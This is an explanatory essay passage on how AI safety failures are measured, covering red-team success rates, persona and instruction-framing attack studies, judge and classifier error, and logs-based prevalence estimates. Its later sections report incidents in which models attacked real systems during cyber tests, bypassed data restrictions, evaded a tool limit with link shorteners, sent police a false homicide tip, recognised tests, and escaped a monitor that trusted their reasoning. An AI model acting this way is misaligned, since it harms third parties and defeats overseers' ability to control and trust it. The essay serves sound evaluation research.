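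The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show that insiders find more biased responses. Participants also rated their own attempts, so when those who were more sensitive to bias reported more successes, they may have attacked better or just counted more responses as biased. Earlier research that Kim and colleagues cite supports the second explanation at least in part, because members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. Participants' distress rose sharply during the session, and the researchers had already turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. Turning them away was right, but it may have excluded some of the people whom the stereotype had hurt most.

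*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) could compare attackers directly because it simulated them. A program rewrote harmful requests in the voices of different invented people and sent them to six models. Without a persona, 15.3% of the attacks succeeded. The rate was 25.7% with one expert persona, 14.3% with a stay-at-home mother and 13.3% with a yoga instructor. When the program invented a new ordinary user for each request, it produced the most varied prompts of any condition, and 16.0% of the attacks succeeded. Simulating experts therefore suits a team that wants a high success rate, while simulating ordinary users may suit one that wants more varied prompts. The researchers acknowledge that the personas can be stereotyped, so these rates don't show what real mothers or yoga instructors would find.

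Deng and colleagues also watched 11 professional red-teamers write their own personas. Those writing as themselves were more reluctant to push toward harmful content than those writing about an invented character. So even an instruction to "write in the first person" could lower a team's success rate.

The instructions given to red-teamers measurably affect how often attacks succeed. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) adapted instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions, which differed in the type of harm and how precisely they named it. One AI attacker then followed each version against five models. Across 20,812 usable attacks, a typical change in the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of target model shifted them by 1.31. These factors would raise a 17% success rate to about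 20% and 21%, respectively.

How much the focus of an exercise matters relative to the system under test depends on which systems are compared. Feffer and colleagues conclude that it matters nearly as much, but their five main targets were all downloadable models. In Cisco's 2026 test, success rates on single prompts ranged from 2% to 65% across systems, a far wider spread than any rewording produced in Feffer's experiment. Feffer and colleagues' other conclusion, that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms its instructions didn't mention, is safer.

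### Dangerous compared with what?

Red-team tests usually count an attack as successful if the model gives a forbidden answer, whether or not that answer makes anyone more dangerous. Wan and colleagues describe a model that responded to a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla. A judge that checks only for refusals would count this as a successful attack, though the joke would deceive nobody. The relevant baseline is what people can do without the model, since even an accurate answer adds little if the same person could have found it with a search engine.

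Measuring how much AI helps novices requires an experiment with people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference wasn't statistically significant.

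This study is better evidence about danger than any attack success rate, because it has the right comparison group and counts what people did. But it is weak evidence that AI made no difference. With nine successes in total, the 95% interval for the gap in success rates runs from about 9 points in favor of the internet group to 6 points in favor of the AI group. In relative terms, AI could have nearly tripled the chance of success or cut it by three-quarters. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The result applies to novices using models from mid-2025. Experts may need help with different steps and could gain more or less from a model.

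### Tests that a model writes

Many red-team prompts now come from AI models, which can produce thousands of them cheaply. The 82% compliance rate for GPT-5.5 on deception came from ASSERT, a system built by Microsoft researchers. They are unusually frank that such a rate describes the conversations their design generates. They combined six deceptive behaviors with four kinds of situation, such as a user who states something false, and had a model write five scenarios for each of the 24 combinations. Running more conversations would make the estimate more precise, but it would still apply to those 24 combinations in equal proportions.

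Fogliato and colleagues add that a model may write too many of the scenarios that are easiest for it to construct. Situations it never produces can't affect the rate. Scenarios from one template also tend to be similar, which makes the usual confidence intervals too narrow. If the compliance rate is higher with a different simulated user, the system may have behaved better, or the user may have given it fewer chances to deceive.

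The scoring rule creates a further problem. A conversation fails if it breaks any one of ten criteria. If the judge wrongly finds a violation of each criterion with probability *a*, independently, then a perfectly honest system fails with probability

1 − (1 − *a*)¹⁰

If *a* is only 2%, the result is 18%, and the reported compliance rate would be 82%, the same as GPT-5.5's. The match is a coincidence, since nobody has measured the judge's error rate and not every criterion applies to every conversation. But splitting a rubric into finer criteria can lower a system's score even if its behavior doesn't change.

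Fogliato and colleagues argue that an auditor can't say anything about ordinary use without naming a target population and explaining how the test relates to it. A developer could start by measuring what share of its logged conversations resembles each of the 24 combinations and reweighting the results to match. The reweighted results would still leave out every kind of conversation the generator didn't produce.

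## Samples of real use: how often failures happen

A company that runs a chatbot has its logs, so it can estimate the *prevalence* of a behavior, or how often it occurs in actual use, which a red-team test can't do. The simplest method is to have people read a random sample of conversations, but the most serious failures are so rare that a reader might get through thousands of ordinary chats before finding one, and most users don't expect strangers to read their messages. Developers therefore have an AI model classify the conversations and ask people to check some of its classifications.

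### Counting something rare

Privacy also limits how such results can be checked. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) studied how the company's ChatGPT responds to users with different names. They removed personal details from private chats, had GPT-4o compare the responses, and published only totals and general descriptions. To find out whether people agreed with GPT-4o, they showed human raters responses to messages from two public collections, not the private chats used for the main result.

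Even an accurate classifier can badly overstate a rare behavior. Suppose that the behavior occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, and that the classifier catches 90% of these cases but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other conversations. A sample of a million conversations then gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Behavior absent | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
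| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 0.109% of conversations, 11 times the true prevalence, and 92% of its flags are wrong.

An auditor can try to subtract the expected false flags, as with a red-team judge, but the result is very sensitive to the assumed false positive rate. Raising that rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000 pushes the estimated prevalence below zero, and lowering it to 0.9 in 1,000 doubles the estimate. Measuring the false positive rate to within 10% would require labeling about 400,000 conversations by hand.

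Having people read the 1,090 flagged conversations to find the 90 real cases takes far less work. The ten that the classifier missed are harder to find. Someone who read 10,000 unflagged conversations would probably find none, and by the rule for zero failures, there could still be about 300 missed cases in the million.

Running the classifier again won't reveal an error it makes consistently. When Fogliato and colleagues had one judge score the same deception transcripts five more times, the compliance rate stayed between 81% and 83%, but a different judge's scores gave a rate of 95%.

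### Three figures about distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the shares of ChatGPT users and messages that show signs of a mental health crisis. It also reports tests on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations in each category. The last column shows how often the previous and updated versions of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in those tests.

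| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Compliance on difficult conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50%, then 97% |

News outlets reported these figures differently. KTNV, a television station, reported a 65% drop in undesired responses and noted that suicidal conversations are rare. *ChatGPT*, a heise online article, began with the "millions of people" who discuss suicidal plans with the chatbot every week. The Decoder calculated that the number was 1.2 million, based on about 800 million weekly users.

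OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If the shares haven't changed, about 1.8 million people a week now show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 840,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But the shares are more than a year old, and the new users may differ from the earlier ones.

The head count helps a company or health service judge how much crisis support people may need. The share is better for tracking changes over time, since it doesn't rise just because ChatGPT has more users. Neither figure shows whether ChatGPT makes people suicidal. Testing that would require comparing its users with similar people who don't use it.

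OpenAI picked the difficult test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and says that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The results are useful for comparing versions of the model, but multiplying the 9% failure rate by the head count doesn't show that 162,000 suicidal people get a bad response each week.

OpenAI also estimated that the update reduced bad responses about suicide and self-harm in real traffic by 65%. It didn't give the starting rate, so this could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. In the difficult tests, failures on suicide and self-harm fell by 61%, from 23% to 9%, which is close to the estimate for real traffic. Failures on psychosis and mania fell by 89% in the difficult tests, compared with 65% in real traffic. A large gain on hard cases can therefore overstate the improvement for ordinary users.

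The prevalence figures depend heavily on the classifier. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, a false positive rate of only 1 in 10,000 could account for the whole figure. OpenAI acknowledges it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. It doesn't publish the classifier's error rates. Better classifiers may not resolve every case, since the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

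### The same message under another name

The study of users' names was a matched-pair audit that used real requests. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so Eloundou and colleagues took the first message of a stored chat and generated new responses as if the user had a different name. They drew on 1.1 million English messages that paying subscribers wrote up to January 2024, and tested six models.

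The researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether each pair of responses reflected a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. Random variation in the answers also produces such pairs, so the researchers subtracted the number of pairs that reversed the stereotype.

In random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for at least five of the six models. But when users asked for a story, the rate was above 2% for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other models' rates were below 1% on every task. The overall average is low partly because most requests leave little room for stereotypes.

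These rates also apply only to chats in which the model knows the user's name. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the name in about 15% of chats, so a rate of 0.1% would mean that roughly 0.015% of all chats were affected, if the chats with a known name were typical. The results on gender are more reliable than those on race, because GPT-4o's ratings correlated strongly with people's ratings for gender (0.86) but weakly for comparisons between Hispanic and white names (0.34).

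With real messages, the researchers didn't have to invent typical requests, but they changed only the name, so the original user's topic and writing style stayed the same. This design therefore won't detect whether ChatGPT gives worse answers to people who write less fluent English. The researchers also couldn't replay whole conversations, because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else. As a result, the study leaves out failures that develop over many messages, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can break down in long conversations.

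### Political bias among all responses

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. The company also wrote roughly 500 test questions on 100 topics, each phrased from five political positions, and used GPT-5 to score the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). Its models stayed close to objective on neutral questions but showed "moderate" bias on emotionally charged ones. The worst-case score was 0.138 for an older model, o3, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than earlier ones.

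The 0.138 is a score for how biased the answers were, not the share that were biased, so it can't be compared with the 0.01%. The two figures also cover different sets of answers. The 0.01% is a share of all ChatGPT responses, and OpenAI says it is low partly because political questions are rare. If 1% of all responses concern politics, fewer than 1% of those are biased, but up to 10% could be if only 0.1% of responses concern politics.

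MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, rejected OpenAI's assurances and cited other studies that had found a left-wing slant. If those studies asked only about politics, they could be right without contradicting the 0.01% figure. But their questions may not represent what users ask. Hall, a researcher interviewed by Stanford GSB, says that political quizzes don't imitate how people really use chatbots, so it is hard to gauge the size of the slant in practice. The most useful figure would be the share of biased answers among real political conversations, which OpenAI could calculate from its logs.

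OpenAI's estimate also depends on what counts as a "sign" of bias. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero, so the estimate for real traffic must use a threshold above zero, which the company doesn't specify.

### Does a replay look like a test?

Developers also have reason to use real traffic because models often recognize artificial tests. In a set of extreme invented scenarios, Claude Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested, according to an Anthropic report quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. Anthropic concluded that the model's behavior in those scenarios probably didn't represent what it would do in a real emergency.

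A real user's message should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, but Eloundou and colleagues didn't measure whether their models recognized the replays. Old messages can also contain clues, such as references to past events.

Replaying an AI agent's work is harder, because its actions change the websites and files it sees next. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of incidents in which its models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to be in a simulation, but someone had left the internet connection open by mistake. The researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from saved points in one of these runs and edited the evidence it could see. Clearer evidence that the targets were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

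They also simulated the incident to test newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The 30% could therefore be higher than their rate on the real internet, or lower if models behave better when they suspect a test. Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a model behaves in use is an open research problem.

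### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

A representative test can still be too small to catch rare failures. A model that fails once in a million requests will probably pass a test of 1,000, then fail many times a day in a service with billions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from tests in which none occurred, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

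Even a request that the model usually refuses has a small chance of producing the unwanted answer. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, estimated this chance for every request in a small test, either by sending the request repeatedly or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. They then looked at how the chance for the riskiest request grows as the number of requests, *n*, increases. If *p* is that chance, their forecast has the form

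−log *p* = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are constants estimated from the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose that the riskiest of 100 requests has a 0.03% chance of producing the answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1.8% chance. In natural logarithms, −log *p* has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase, it will be 2 at 10,000 requests and 1 at 100,000, which means chances of 14% and 37%.

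Many requests that each carry a small risk can together make a failure likely, just as repeated tries at a single request can.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from small subsets, and compared the forecasts with the rest. When they used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. This accuracy is useful to a developer deciding whether a risk is one in a million or one in a hundred, but much less useful for distinguishing a 5% risk from a 40% one.

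Most of these tests measured the chance of one harmful sentence or keyword, because this takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would work in more than half of attempts 75% of the time.

The method assumes that future requests will resemble those in the test, but attackers change their approach when one fails. The researchers also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones requires a factor of a million, and nobody knows whether the same curve holds that far.

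A forecast also doesn't show what the rare failures will look like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for efficiently generating realistic examples of a rare behavior. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat a simple baseline. The baseline generates many transcripts, keeps those that show the behavior, and trains the model to produce more like them. For a one-in-a-million behavior, finding each example takes about a million transcripts.

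### Anthropic's incidents and their denominators

Anthropic's searches of its own records show how much an incident rate depends on which runs are in the denominator. In July 2026, the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected runs, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. It later found a seventh among transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Neither figure includes an incident in the UK AI Security Institute's own tests. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in those tests.

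| Runs examined | Affected runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute's tests of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's July review | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

The last rate is by far the lowest, mainly because most of those transcripts gave the model little or no opportunity to attack a real system. The UK rate applies to one model, without its usual cyber safeguards, on one kind of task, and it comes from so few runs that its 95% confidence interval extends from about 11% to 35%. Four of Anthropic's seven runs were repeats of the same test against the same target, so counting them separately gives that test a lot of weight. None of the three rates measures how often Claude does such things for ordinary users.

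In the wider search, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found all four known incidents again, but a method that catches only half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. The known incidents may also be the easiest to find. When Anthropic tested one kind of monitor on the old transcripts, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. A classifier that takes such claims at face value will miss some of the most worrying cases.

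Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less serious behavior on real websites. Its examples fall into four kinds: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, bypassing a data restriction, and using link shorteners to evade a limit on a web tool. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was dated 18 July, and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September.

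Examples like these can't provide a rate on their own, even if the list is complete. For false tips, a sensible denominator would be the number of runs in which Claude came across a form it could submit. Anthropic attributes most of the behavior to "persistence", meaning working around an obstacle instead of stopping. An auditor would measure that as the share of runs with an obstacle in which Claude got around it. Dividing by all runs would make the rate look lower whenever Anthropic ran more easy tasks.

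The count also depends on how serious an action has to be before it is included. Anthropic's wider search found no further cases as severe as the four known incidents, but this doesn't rule out less severe ones, such as a false police tip. Its earlier monitoring, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, looked for models breaking out of their test environments or using flaws in them, not for models filling in forms on websites they were allowed to visit.

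### What the logs leave out

Even a perfect classifier can count only what is in the logs. Suppose a chatbot handles 100 of its 1,000 users badly, and 80 of them leave. If it treats everyone who stays the same way as before, the next month's logs will cover 920 users, 20 of them badly served. The failure rate will have fallen from 10% to about 2%, although the chatbot has not improved. Logs also can't include misuse that nobody has tried yet. Eloundou and colleagues included only chats they had permission to analyze in this way, and people who withhold permission may differ from those who don't.

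Rates per message can hide the people most affected. If the average ChatGPT user sends 30 messages a week, OpenAI's figures imply about ten messages with suicidal content that week for each user who shows explicit signs of planning or intent. This is a rough estimate, because the message figure also includes implicit signs. An average of ten could mean that everyone in the group sends about ten such messages, or that most send three and a few send more than 100. Those few users may need much more help, and their conversations may be long enough to weaken the safeguards.

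An average failure rate also hides how severe the failures are. A slightly cold reply to a suicidal user and a reply that encourages suicide can each count as one failure. A developer could fix many of the cold replies and report a large improvement even if replies that encourage suicide became more common.

Developers have partial answers to these objections. OpenAI says it doesn't rely on measurements of real use alone, so it also runs difficult tests. Jones and colleagues hope that past requests will represent future ones for many risks, and suggest continuously updating forecasts with live traffic to reflect new kinds of use. Neither approach captures the experiences of users who have left.

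Outsiders can't draw the sample, which is a more basic problem. Eloundou and colleagues published the instructions that pass a name to ChatGPT, so outsiders can repeat much of the study of users' names, but only with public chats. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight group, welcomed Anthropic's October disclosure but said it underscored the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

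Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic says METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and either side could decline to extend it. This is much better access than outsiders usually get, but it covers tests inside the company, not customers' conversations.

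An outside auditor could audit customers' conversations without receiving all the logs. The auditor could choose conversations at random, have the developer run an agreed classifier on its own computers, and receive only the counts. The simulations in *Access Denied* suggest that these counts can be enough to measure gaps between groups. People would still need to read a small sample, with personal details removed, to estimate the classifier's errors, and the auditor would need a way to confirm that the logs were complete.
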